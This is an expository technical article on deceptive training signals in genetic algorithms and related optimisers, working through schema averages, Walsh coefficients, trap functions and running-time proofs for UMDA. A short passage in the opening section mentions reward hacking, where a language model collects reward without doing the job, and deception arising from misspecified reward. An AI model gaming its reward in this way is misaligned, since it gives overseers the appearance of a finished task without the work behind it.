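# Deceptive objectives: when a training signal leads learning away from the intended optimum

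## What it means for a training signal to mislead

A deceptive objective is a training signal whose optimum is the solution its designers wanted, but which leads learning elsewhere. The idea comes from research on genetic algorithms, programs that search for good solutions by loosely imitating natural selection. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, trace it to a 1980 dissertation by Bethke, who constructed functions to mislead such programs. David Goldberg, another early theorist in the field, later called these functions "deceptive".

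An optimiser is any procedure that keeps changing a candidate solution in search of a better score, called the training signal. Researchers call this signal fitness in evolutionary computation and reward in reinforcement learning, and they usually train neural networks with a loss, where lower is better. The intended optimum is the solution that best serves the designers' goal. The optimiser has no access to that goal except through the score, so whether it reaches the intended optimum depends on which solutions score best and how the score changes along the way.

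*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates the problem with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Suppose the score is the distance between the two fingertips. Pulling them apart raises the score slightly, but then the tube tightens and progress stops. This is a local optimum, a point that scores higher than everything near it but lower than some point further away. Escaping requires pushing the fingers together, which lowers the score and seems to make the trap worse. Free fingers would still score highest, so the score has the correct maximum, but trying to raise it one small step at a time leads away from the solution.

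"Deceptive" here describes a training signal that leads an optimiser away from the intended optimum, even if nobody is led to a false belief. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the word in a different sense, for a policy that leads an observer to infer the wrong goal. A flawed signal can contribute to an AI system deceiving people, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists misspecified reward among the sources of that behaviour.

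### Wrong directions, wrong destinations and no directions

Optimisers miss the intended optimum for several reasons, which are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A toy problem illustrates the differences. The candidate solutions are strings of four bits, and the intended optimum is 1111. Each row of the table is a possible training signal, which depends only on how many ones the string contains.

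| Signal | No ones | One | Two | Three | Four (intended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deceptive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Misspecified | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose we run a simple optimiser on each row. It tries every single-bit change, makes the one that raises the signal most, and repeats until no change raises it further. In work on which problems are easy for genetic algorithms, Wilson calls a function "steepest-ascent optimizable" if this procedure reaches the highest value from every starting string, as it does for the helpful row.

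The deceptive row fails this test. At 0110 the signal is 1. Adding a one lowers it to 0 and removing a one raises it to 2, so the optimiser removes ones until it reaches 0000, where the signal is 3 and changing any single bit lowers it. Eleven of the sixteen possible starting strings end there, and only the five that already have three or four ones reach 1111. With the same pattern on twenty bits, only 21 of more than a million starting strings reach the string of all ones.

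The misspecified row passes Wilson's test because the optimiser climbs steadily from any start to the signal's maximum. Although the signal gives good guidance almost everywhere, that maximum is at three ones, one bit short of the 1111 the designers wanted. An optimiser that started at 1111 would move away from it.

With the uninformative row, the optimiser succeeds from the same five starts as with the deceptive row and gets stuck from the same eleven. An optimiser that also makes random moves will drift on the flat signal until it reaches 1111, though for long strings it may never reach the optimum in practice. On the deceptive signal, however, steps towards 1111 lower the score, so selection keeps undoing them.

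More search therefore helps in only some of these cases. An optimiser with unlimited time could check every string, and it would return the right answer on the deceptive and uninformative signals but always return the wrong one on the misspecified signal. Anyone who responds to a disappointing result by optimising harder is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the signal's optimum is the intended one.

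Misspecification usually enters through a proxy, a signal that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a proxy reward as a weighted sum, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true quality of an output, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the proxy matches the goal. If α = 0.5, an output with q = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.5, while an output with q = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.8, so the lower-quality output of the two maximizes the proxy reward.

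An error in the proxy does not always move it, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misspecification by the gap between proxy and true reward for each action in each situation, and says that reward hacking occurs wherever the proxy is far too high. But a proxy can badly overrate a poor action and still rank it below the best one, in which case the optimum stays where it was. What matters is whether the errors change which solution comes out on top. (When they do, the results can look like the reward hacking that developers report from language models, where a model collects reward without doing the job.)

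Real signals can combine these faults. A reward for a long task may be flat until the task is nearly complete, then slope towards a dead end, and have its peak at an outcome its designers would reject. Lehman and Stanley write that the slope of an objective function may be "misleading or uninformative", and they treat both as symptoms of one underlying problem.

If someone can produce the intended solution by other means, scoring it with the training signal provides a partial check. If it scores lower than the solution the optimiser found, the signal has the wrong optimum. If it scores higher, the optimiser has missed a better-scoring solution, which suggests a problem with the signal's guidance or the search procedure. A higher score doesn't rule out misspecification, however, because a third solution might outscore both. For many ambitious goals, this check is impossible because nobody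 has the intended solution.

### Schemata, averages and gradients

The optimiser in the toy problem looked at one string at a time. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, copies the fitter ones, occasionally flips bits (mutation) and swaps segments between pairs of strings (crossover). Theorists use schemata to describe what such a search responds to. A schema is a pattern that fixes some bits and leaves the others free. In the schema 1\*0, the star stands for either value, so the schema covers the strings 100 and 110. The order of a schema is the number of bits it fixes, so 1\*0 has order two.

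The average of a schema is the mean fitness of all the strings it covers:

u(s) = (1/|s|) Σ f(x), summed over every string x in the schema s,

where |s| is the number of strings in s and f is the fitness function. Schemata compete when they fix the same positions with different values, as 1\*\*\* and 0\*\*\* do.

A genetic algorithm estimates these averages implicitly, because every string in the population is a sample from all the schemata it matches, and a string of length l matches 2^l of them. Forrest and Mitchell point out that the estimates become reliable much earlier for low-order schemata than for high-order ones. About half of a random population matches 1\*\*\*…\*, whereas few strings or none match a schema that fixes every bit. According to the building-blocks hypothesis, the algorithm first settles on low-order schemata with high averages and then uses crossover to assemble them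 into longer patterns. Whether crossover works this way is disputed, but the hypothesis explains why researchers came to look for problems in low-order averages.

The deceptive row of the table has that trouble at every level below the complete string. Strings that match 0\*\*\* average 1.5, and strings that match 1\*\*\* average 1.125. By symmetry the same holds at each of the four positions, so a search that settles one bit at a time picks 0 four times. Among pairs, 00\*\* averages 2, 11\*\* averages 1.25, and the mixed pairs do worse than either. Among triples, 000\* averages 2.5 and 111\* averages 2. The order reverses only for complete strings, where 1111 scores 4 and 0000 scores 3.

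Neural networks have adjustable real numbers instead of bits, and their optimisers use gradients. A gradient lists the signal's slope with respect to each of these numbers, which together give the direction in which the signal rises fastest from the current point. Training takes a small step in that direction, or in the opposite direction to reduce a loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Like the optimiser that tried single-bit changes, this procedure uses local information. A schema average, by contrast, covers strings from across the search space, so a result about schemata does not automatically hold for gradients.

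### Two definitions of deception

Under Goldberg's 1987 definition, as Lehman and Stanley summarise it, a problem is deceptive if combining its lower-order building blocks does not lead to a global optimum. The definition concerns the function and its encoding. Given the fitness of every string, anyone can calculate the schema averages and determine whether the problem is deceptive without running a search.

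Later authors defined degrees of deception. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, call a function deceptive of order m if the schemata of some non-optimal string win every competition up to that order. They call a function with a single best string fully deceptive if the schemata containing that string's bitwise complement win at every order below the full string length. The toy signal is fully deceptive in this sense, and they credit Goldberg with the first such function, on three bits. The inferior string that the averages lead towards is called the deceptive attractor. According to Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, a simple genetic algorithm often converges to the attractor on such functions.

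Deception in the building-block sense does not measure how difficult a problem is. Forrest and Mitchell object to the habit of calling deceptive problems hard and all others easy. A genetic algorithm can succeed easily where the deception is slight, and it fails on some functions with no deception. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion by measuring how closely fitness tracks distance from the optimum. They report that this measure correctly identifies deceptive problems that are easy and non-deceptive problems that are difficult. It requires a known optimum, so it is more useful to theorists than to engineers.

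Forrest and Mitchell add that deception is strictly a property of how a problem is represented, not of the problem itself. Recoding the strings changes the low-order averages, so it may turn a deceptive function into an easy one, but finding a recoding that does this is usually intractable.

Lehman and Stanley chose a much looser definition that is closer to what practitioners care about. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable amount of time. They acknowledge that this departs from Goldberg's definition, and they intend it to isolate cases where the objective function is at fault. The definition does not require computing schema averages for robot controllers, and it suited their experiments, in which a search that ignored the goal solved robot mazes faster than one that pursued it.

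The drawback of this definition is that whether a signal counts as misleading depends on the algorithm as well as the signal. A different population size or mutation rate might turn a failure into a success, and the definition uses "reasonable" twice without setting a threshold. Applying it also requires running the algorithm. Lehman and Stanley accept this because, they argue, nobody can know in general what an algorithm will do on a given problem without running it.

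The two definitions can disagree in either direction. A slightly deceptive function that a genetic algorithm still solves is deceptive by Goldberg's definition but not by Lehman and Stanley's. The function in the table's uninformative row can be the reverse. Strings that match 1\*\*\* average 0.5 and strings that match 0\*\*\* average 0, and at every order the schema containing 1111 has the highest average, so the function is not deceptive by Goldberg's definition. In a fifty-bit version, however, only one string among more than a thousand trillion is good. A population of a few thousand will almost certainly never include it, so every average the search can estimate will be zero. A reasonable algorithm will then fail in any reasonable time, which makes the function deceptive by Lehman and Stanley's definition.

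That flat signal counts as deceptive under the 2011 definition. But Lehman and Stanley also write that a deceptive objective function actively points the wrong way, which a flat one does not do. Their definition is broader than their description of deception, and a failed run alone cannot show that a signal pointed the wrong way.

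## Exact analysis: when averages over partial solutions favour the wrong answer

Goldberg's fully deceptive three-bit function is small enough to work through completely. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, lists its eight values:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

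The best string is 111. But the four strings that begin with 0 average 19, while the four that begin with 1 average only 11, because 101 and 110 score zero. Every other comparison of averages also favours the wrong answer.

| Bits fixed | Schema containing 000 | Schema containing 111 | Mixed schemata |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 11 | none |
| Second | 17 | 13 | none |
| Third | 16 | 14 | none |
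| First and second | 27 | 15 | 11 and 7 |
| First and third | 25 | 15 | 13 and 7 |
| Second and third | 21 | 15 | 13 and 11 |

The schemata containing 000 win all six competitions. A search that fixes even one bit on this evidence rules out 111, and the best value it can then find is 28.

### Which term identifies the optimum

Bethke used Walsh functions to work out which interactions among the bits produce such a pattern. Each of the three bits is represented by a sign, s₁, s₂ or s₃, which is +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. Any function on three bits is a sum of eight terms: a constant, one for each bit, one for each pair, and one for the triple. Each term is a number, the Walsh coefficient, times the product of the signs involved.

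To find a coefficient, take the average fitness of the strings where the product is +1, subtract the average where it is −1, and halve the result. For the first bit this gives (19 − 11)/2 = 4, and for the other two it gives 2 and 1. For the first pair, the product is +1 when the two bits match. Matching strings average 21 and the others average 9, so the coefficient is 6. The remaining pairs give 5 and 3. For the triple, the product is +1 when the string has an even number of ones. Those four strings average 7, and the four with an odd number of ones average 23, so the coefficient is −8. The constant is the overall mean, 15. Altogether:

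f = 15 + 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + 6s₁s₂ + 5s₁s₃ + 3s₂s₃ − 8s₁s₂s₃

This formula gives the schema averages. If a schema leaves a bit free, half its strings get +1 from that bit and half get −1, so every term involving that bit cancels. The average of 00\* is therefore 15 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 27. The triple term involves all three bits, so it cancels in every schema with a free bit. Without it, the formula would give 000 a fitness of 36 and 111 a fitness of 22. Adding it lowers 000 to 28 and raises 111 to 30, so 111 is the optimum only because of the triple term, which is missing from every average over partial solutions.

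The product of two signs stays the same when both bits flip, so a pair term contributes equally to a string and to its complement, the string with every bit reversed. The same is true of any term with an even number of bits. The gap between 111 and 000 therefore comes entirely from the terms with an odd number of bits, and equals 2 × (8 − 4 − 2 − 1) = 2.

Bethke's recipe for misleading functions, as Liepins and Vose present it, has the same structure. He gave each individual bit a coefficient of 1, gave every group of d + 1 bits a suitable negative coefficient, and set all other coefficients to zero. The best string is then all ones, but every schema competition up to order d favours zeros. The recipe requires d to be even.

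Bethke also proposed that a function should be easy for a genetic algorithm if its coefficients shrink quickly as terms involve more bits and bits further apart. The algorithm can then estimate the important averages early, and crossover seldom breaks up short patterns. The condition was a theoretical tool and impractical as a test, because computing all the coefficients requires the fitness of every possible string. Forrest and Mitchell remark that just running the algorithm takes much less computation.

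### Why two bits are not enough

Full deception needs at least three bits. To see why, suppose 11 is the single best two-bit string and both single-bit comparisons favour 0. Then

f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11), and

f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(01) and f(10) from both sides leaves f(00) > f(11), which contradicts the assumption. So the averages can favour the wrong value for at most one of the two bits. In Walsh terms, the only interaction on two bits is the pairwise term, which has the same value at 11 and 00.

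Averages can mislead on just one bit, a case Goldberg called the minimal deceptive problem. In one example, f(00) = 5, f(01) = 8, f(10) = 0 and f(11) = 10. Strings beginning with 0 average 6.5 and strings beginning with 1 average 5, so the averages wrongly favour 0 for the first bit, though they correctly favour 1 for the second. This deception is harmless to an optimiser that changes one bit at a time, which goes from 00 to 01 and then to 11. If the values of 00 and 01 are swapped, the averages for the first bit don't change and the second bit still favours 1, but 00 becomes a local optimum and the optimiser gets stuck if it starts there. The same degree of deception can therefore trap an optimiser or have no effect on it, depending on which strings have which values.

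### Why the attractor is the optimum's complement

In Goldberg's function, the averages lead to 000, the complement of the optimum. Yang credits Whitley, another genetic-algorithm theorist, with a theorem that the averages lead to the optimum's complement in every fully deceptive function with a single optimum.

If full deception means that the schema containing the optimum loses every competition below the full length, then the winning bits form the complement of the optimum. Only two schemata compete over the first bit, and the one containing the optimum loses, so the winner has the opposite bit. The same happens at every other position.

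The definition that Forrest and Mitchell adapt from Whitley requires only that the lower-order winners lead towards some string other than the best one. The first two-bit function above meets that condition, because its winners, 0\* and \*1, combine to give 01, which differs from the optimum by one bit. The complement result requires a stronger definition, in which the lower-order winners are wrong at every bit.

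Whitley showed that the attractor is either a local optimum or one bit away from one. Call the attractor a, and suppose some neighbour scores higher. Let b be its best neighbour. Let c be b with any other bit flipped, and let a′ be a with that same bit flipped. The strings a and a′ make up a schema with one free bit, and b and c make up a competing one. The attractor's schema has the higher average, so f(a) + f(a′) > f(b) + f(c). Since b scores at least as well as a′, c must score less than a, and therefore less than b. The only other neighbour of b is a, which also scores less, so b is a local optimum.

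A similar comparison limits how much fitness a misled search can lose. The schema containing a and a′ also has a higher average fitness than the one containing the optimum and its neighbour. If no string has negative fitness, then f(a) + f(a′) exceeds the optimum's fitness, so at least one of the two scores more than half as much as the optimum. In Goldberg's function the attractor scores 28 out of 30. Forrest and Mitchell complain that several standard deceptive problems have a runner-up so close to the best solution that for many applications it would not matter which one the algorithm found. Full deception in this technical sense describes the direction in which the search is led, and the resulting loss of fitness may be small.

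When a function has two optima that are complements of each other, a deceptive attractor cannot be the complement of either one, because that string is the other optimum. Deb and colleagues studied such functions and placed the deceptive attractors halfway between the optima, at the strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones. On six bits there are two optima and 20 attractors, and the number of attractors grows exponentially with the length of the string.

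Yang based a search method on the complement result. When most of the population agrees on the value of certain bits, his algorithm occasionally flips all those bits at once in an individual, which can move it from an attractor to the opposite string. He tested this on ten copies of Goldberg's function joined end to end, with 100 runs per setting. With two-point crossover and a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, the ordinary algorithm found the optimum in 5 runs and the modified one in 81. But at a mutation rate of about 0.03, the flipping step made little difference. The test suited the method unusually well, since every block had its optimum exactly opposite its attractor.

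### Changing the representation

Recoding the strings is another way to deal with deception. Liepins and Vose constructed fully deceptive functions of every length above two and showed that a single recoding makes each of them fully easy, meaning the schema containing the optimum wins every competition. Their recoding sets each bit of the original string according to whether a sum of new bits is odd or even.

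Applied directly to Goldberg's function, it corrects everything except one pair of positions. If we read the original string from right to left first, the last error disappears too. The original first bit is then 1 when the new code has an odd number of ones, the second when the new first and third bits differ, and the third when the new second and third bits differ. The function becomes:

| New code | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
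|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original string | 000 | 111 | 101 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 011 | 100 |
| Fitness | 28 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 14 |

The optimum is now at 001, next to the old attractor. For the first bit, 0 averages 20 and 1 averages 10. For the second, 0 averages 21 and 1 averages 9. For the third, 0 averages 7 and 1 averages 23. The averages for pairs of bits also favour the optimum. 00\* averages 29, 0\*1 averages 26 and \*01 averages 28, each the highest of the four settings for its pair. The optimiser from the toy problem reaches the optimum from all eight starting strings, compared with only four under the original coding.

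The recoding changes no fitness values, but we could choose it only because we already knew all eight. It is also reversible. Applying it backwards to the easy version would create a deceptive function, so a coding that helps with one problem can make another harder.

### Does deception explain difficulty?

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) wrote in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that most theoretical work at the time assumed deception was the leading cause of difficulty for genetic algorithms. In *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, Das and Whitley (1991) argued for the claim in the title.

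The claim has some logic behind it. If no competition is misleading, the single-bit averages all point to the optimum. It could then be found by sampling random strings, comparing the averages at each position and writing down the winning bits. A problem that such a crude method can solve is hardly challenging. The paper's subtitle, *Global Search by Solving Order-1 Hyperplanes*, presumably refers to this method ("hyperplane" is another word for schema).

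A search can be misled even when the exact averages favour the right answer, because it estimates them from a limited number of samples. Consider ten-bit strings where 1111111111 scores 1024, every other string beginning with 1 scores 0, and every string beginning with 0 scores 1. Strings beginning with 1 average 2 and strings beginning with 0 average 1, so the averages correctly favour 1 for the first bit. In every competition between schemata, the one containing the optimum has the highest average, so the function is not deceptive. But a random population of fifty has only about a one in twenty chance of including the best string. Without it, every string beginning with 1 in that population scores 0, and the sample averages favour 0 for the first bit. Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Grefenstette and Baker of a similar function, where high variance within a correct low-order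 schema produced sampling errors that misled the algorithm.

In *Deception Considered Harmful*, Grefenstette (1992) objected to the averages used to define deception, which weight every string in a schema equally. A genetic algorithm evaluates only the strings in its current population, which is a roughly even sample at the start but stops being one as soon as selection begins. Grefenstette used the term "static building-block hypothesis" for the assumption that the uniform averages guide the search.

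On Goldberg's function, the two kinds of average can diverge quickly. Suppose a very large population starts with all eight strings equally common, and each string is copied in proportion to its fitness, with no crossover or mutation. After one round, strings with a 1 in the second position have an average fitness of 26.6, against 24.4 for strings with a 0. In the third position, 1 leads by 28.1 to 22.9. In the first position, 0 is still ahead by 25.6 to 24.9, but after a second round 1 leads by 27.1 to 25.8. Two rounds of selection therefore reverse every single-bit comparison, so that all of them favour the optimum.

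A genetic algorithm could still find the problem hard. Crossing 111 with 000 can produce 011 or 110, which score nothing, so crossover works against the gains from selection. A small population searching a long string may also contain no copy of the best solution for selection to amplify. But the calculation supports Grefenstette's objection that the uniform averages describe the first generation and can be wrong about the third. Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* had extended the analysis to include the expected disruption from crossover and mutation. This makes the analysis more realistic, but it doesn't address Grefenstette's objection, which concerns the skewed sample that selection leaves behind.

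### The Tanese functions

Forrest and Mitchell set out to explain experiments from Reiko Tanese's 1989 dissertation. Tanese wanted test functions of adjustable difficulty, so she built them from Walsh terms. Each function took 32-bit strings and had 32 terms, all of the same order, with randomly chosen bits and random coefficients between 0 and 5. She then picked a random string and adjusted the signs so that every term added to that string's value, which guaranteed that it was an optimum. By Bethke's reasoning, the low-order functions should have been fairly easy.

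Tanese generated 64 functions of order four and ran the genetic algorithm five times on each. It found the optimum at least once on only 3 of them. Hill climbing, which restarts the toy problem's optimiser from a random string whenever it gets stuck, succeeded on 23 with the same number of fitness evaluations. Splitting the population into small independent groups raised the genetic algorithm's total to 15 at best. None of the methods found the optimum on the order-eight functions, although hill climbing came closer.

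Forrest and Mitchell repeated the order-eight experiments and then changed one feature at a time, running each version on 20 random functions.

| String length and method | Runs that found the optimum | Average best fitness (% of optimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, genetic algorithm | 0 of 20 | 88.1 |
| 32 bits, no crossover | 0 of 20 | 88.4 |
| 32 bits, each term confined to a window of ten positions | 0 of 20 | 92.3 |
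| 32 bits, hill climbing | 0 of 20 | 95.4 |
| 128 bits, genetic algorithm | 19 of 20 | 99.97 |
| 128 bits, no crossover | 17 of 20 | 99.85 |
| 128 bits, hill climbing | 20 of 20 | 100 |

Lengthening the strings made by far the biggest difference, even though it makes the search space vastly larger. Forrest and Mitchell attribute this to reduced overlap between terms. With 32 terms of eight bits each on a 32-bit string, an average bit belongs to eight terms, so a change that improves one term is likely to damage others. On a 128-bit string, an average bit belongs to only two terms, and the algorithm can improve each term almost independently. In the 32-bit runs, the population typically settled within about thirty generations on strings that satisfied one subset of the terms, and could not satisfy more without losing some of those.

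Crossover contributed almost nothing in either case. In an order-eight function, every schema that fixes fewer than eight bits has the same average fitness because all the terms cancel. This leaves crossover with no low-order building blocks to combine. Hill climbing can still make progress because it compares individual strings, not schema averages. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of every term that contains it, which usually changes the fitness and gives the climber a direction to follow.

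Goldberg suggested that these functions might still contain deception, but Forrest and Mitchell proved that they cannot be fully deceptive. If a schema matches the optimum at all its fixed positions, its average is the sum of all terms that lie entirely within those positions. Every one of these terms is positive at the optimum, so no competing schema can have a higher average.

Tanese used only terms of even order, so the complement of any optimum scores just as high, and every competition has at least two winners. Forrest and Mitchell constructed a five-bit example in which one winning schema of order four contains no string with a fitness above 2, although the optimum scores 6. The definition of deception was written for single winners, so it is debatable whether this case counts, and they left open whether Tanese's original functions had the same property. Either way, reducing the overlap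 in their experiments was enough to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success.

They also warned against judging genetic algorithms in general by this result. The Tanese functions are unusual in having no low-order information at all, and crossover might have a real advantage on a function whose partial solutions do combine. The results do show that a hard problem need not be deceptive, at least if deception means that the optimum's schemata have lower average fitness than their competitors.

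Mitchell and colleagues designed their "Royal Road" functions to study a favourable case, with no deception and with layers of building blocks that should be ideal for crossover. One function divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks and rewards each block made entirely of ones, with further rewards for completed pairs of blocks, for each completed half, and for the whole string. They report that such functions can still be made arbitrarily difficult, for instance by removing the lower layers, so that the search gets no reward until it completes a much larger block.

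In *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, Louis and Rawlins describe a class of partially deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms but hard for hill climbers that make random changes. They argue that solving these problems requires recombination, and preliminary comparisons of an algorithm with and without two-point crossover supported this. Crossover may jump over a low-fitness region by combining two good partial solutions, whereas the region can stop an optimiser that has to pass through it.

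### Fitness and distance

If deception predicts difficulty poorly, perhaps some other property of the function does better. Jones and Forrest's measure, the fitness-distance correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between a string's fitness and the number of bits in which it differs from the optimum:

r = Cov(f, d) / (σ_f σ_d),

where d is the distance to the optimum and the σ's are standard deviations. When higher fitness is better, r = −1 is ideal, because fitness then rises steadily as the distance shrinks. A positive r means that fitness tends to rise as the search moves away.

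For Goldberg's function, the covariance over all eight strings is 3.5 and r is about 0.32, which correctly indicates that fitness leads away from 111. The covariance equals half the sum of the single-bit Walsh coefficients, 4, 2 and 1, because the distance from 111 is the number of zeros, which depends on each bit separately and has no covariance with the pair or triple terms. Those higher-order terms affect r only by increasing the spread of fitness values. When calculated over all strings, the measure therefore summarises the same order-one averages that the definition of deception starts from, and Grefenstette's objection to uniform averages applies to it too.

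This also explains why the correlation can fail to predict difficulty. The Tanese functions have no single-bit terms, so their correlation with distance from any fixed optimum is zero, both for the 32-bit functions that the genetic algorithm failed to solve and for the 128-bit ones that it solved in 19 out of 20 runs.

Altenberg (1997) constructed a counterexample to this measure, a function that is easy for a genetic algorithm but shows no relationship between fitness and distance from the optimum. Fitness falls with the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string, so 00001111, with one switch, is fitter than 01010101, with seven. If each switch lowers fitness by the same amount, the function consists entirely of terms for pairs of neighbouring bits, and its correlation with distance from the string of all ones is exactly zero. Single-point crossover still works well, because joining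 the left part of one string to the right part of another preserves the unbroken runs on both sides and adds at most one new switch, at the cut. The number of differing bits does not reflect this, because one crossover can change many bits at once.

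## Running-time proofs: what deception costs a search algorithm

Schema averages and fitness-distance correlation describe a function, but neither reliably predicts how long a search will take. Running-time proofs bound that time directly, for one algorithm at a time. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) defines running time as the number of solutions an algorithm evaluates until it first tries an optimal one. Because the algorithm makes random choices, a proof either bounds the average running time or gives a bound that holds with high probability.

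The proofs concern how the number of evaluations grows with the string length n. If it is of order n³, doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight. If it is exponential in n, adding a fixed number of bits doubles the work. These results leave out constant factors, which can be large, and all computation except evaluations, on the assumption that evaluating a solution is the slowest step.

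### The trap function

The deceptive row of the toy problem is a trap function of width four. A trap function on k bits has the value k if all the bits are 1s, and otherwise k − 1 minus the number of 1s. Changing a 0 to a 1 lowers the value unless it is the last 0, in which case the value rises from 0 to k.

To see which value the averages favour for the first bit, suppose it is 0. The other k − 1 bits contain (k − 1)/2 ones on average, so the average value is also (k − 1)/2. If the first bit is 1, the extra one lowers the average by 1. But one of the 2^(k−1) strings in this half is all ones. It scores k where the falling rule would have given −1, which adds (k + 1)/2^(k−1) to the average. The gap in favour of zeros is therefore

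1 − (k + 1)/2^(k−1).

| Width of the trap | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of zeros | −0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.98 |

At width two the averages are higher for ones, and at width three they are equal. (Goldberg's three-bit function is deceptive because it uses different values.) From width four onwards the averages are higher for zeros, and the gap approaches 1 as the all-ones string becomes too rare to affect the average.

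A trap of width two still has a local optimum at 00. Its values are 1 for 00, 0 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11, so changing either bit of 00 lowers the score. The trap can therefore stop an optimiser that changes one bit at a time, even though a 1 in either position gives a higher average score than a 0.

### One probability per bit

An estimation-of-distribution algorithm repeatedly samples solutions from a probability model and refits the model to the best of them. The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) uses one of the simplest models, which stores only the probability of a 1 at each bit position. These probabilities start at 1/2. In each round, the algorithm samples λ strings, selects the μ fittest, and sets each probability to the share of ones at that position among the selected strings. It keeps every probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n so that no bit becomes permanently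 fixed.

Suppose we run UMDA on a trap of width five with a very large population and select the better half in each round. At the start all 32 strings are equally common.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Strings out of 32 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Selected | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 16 selected strings contain 80 bits, 28 of them ones, so every probability falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The next two rounds lower it to 0.19 and then 0.06. By the fourth round, more than half of the sampled strings are 00000, and the probability drops to its floor.

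The fall reinforces itself. If each of the other bits is 1 with probability p, the gap in favour of zeros becomes 1 − (k + 1)p^(k−1), which grows as p shrinks. At width five, the gap is positive when p is below about 0.64.

Deception would not matter on a single block, because a large first sample would almost certainly include 11111. But if we join twenty blocks end to end and add up their values, the optimal string must have 11111 in every block. Lehre and Nguyen (2019), in *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception*, cite such joined traps as a known failure of UMDA, in which the probabilities of sampling a one fall to their lower limit. On 100 bits that limit is 0.01, so the chance of sampling 11111 in a given block is one in ten billion.

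### DeceptiveLeadingBlocks

Lehre and Nguyen suspected that joined traps of width five might be just as hard for ordinary evolutionary algorithms as for UMDA, so they constructed a milder function, DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, meant to be hard for UMDA alone. It divides the string into blocks of two bits and scores them from left to right. Each 11 scores 2 points until the first block that is not 11. That block scores 1 if it is 00 and 0 if it is 01 or 10, and all later blocks score 0.

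For example, 11 00 11 01 scores 3: two points for the first block and one for the 00. Changing the second block to 01 or 10 lowers the score to 2. Changing it to 11 raises the score to at least 4, and here to 6, because the third block is already 11 and now counts.

A simple evolutionary algorithm that flips each bit with probability 1/n can leave a 00 block only by flipping both bits in the same step. This takes on the order of n² attempts, and there are n/2 blocks, so the total is at most on the order of n³. Lehre and Nguyen proved this bound for several algorithms that use only mutation and for genetic algorithms with crossover, given suitable population sizes.

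For UMDA, they proved that the average running time is at least exponential in μ, the number of selected strings. The theorem requires μ to exceed 1.4% of λ, to be at least a constant multiple of log n, and to grow more slowly than n. If μ grows like √n, the time is exponential in √n. If μ grows only like log n, the bound is weaker and allows polynomial time. They also found that UMDA needs at most order n³ evaluations under extremely strong selection, with λ at least of order μ², provided λ is not too large. The paper's abstract omits the upper limit on μ, but that limit turned out to be decisive.

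The proof relies on genetic drift, the random movement of a model's probabilities when the score gives no information about a bit. While the search works on the early blocks, the later blocks don't affect which strings it selects, so their probabilities change only because a finite sample rarely contains exactly the expected share of ones. With μ = 100, a probability of 0.5 typically moves by about 0.05 in one round, and these movements accumulate. After roughly 3μ rounds, the variance reaches about 95% of its maximum, so many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

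Some blocks therefore already have low probabilities when the search reaches them. If those probabilities are below about μ/λ, the selected strings contain too few 11s for the pattern to persist, and 00 takes over within on the order of log μ rounds. To escape, the algorithm must sample about μ²/λ strings with 11 in that block in a single round. With μ/λ held constant, this number grows in proportion to μ, so a larger population makes escape exponentially less likely.

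### The reply: larger populations

A large enough population can also prevent the drift. Doerr and Krejca (2020) proved in *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* that UMDA then solves DeceptiveLeadingBlocks efficiently. (Epistasis means interaction among bits.) If μ is at least a suitable multiple of n log n and the algorithm selects a small enough fraction of its samples, then with probability at least 1 − 9/n it needs at most λ(n/2 + 2e ln n) evaluations. This bound is of order n² log n when λ is of order n log n.

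UMDA completes about one block per round, so it reaches the last block after about n/2 rounds. With μ of order n log n, the probabilities for blocks it has not yet reached stay close to 1/2 throughout. When UMDA reaches a block, that block's probabilities may dip for one round, but in the next round enough sampled strings still have 11 there to fill the whole selection. The probabilities then jump to their upper limit.

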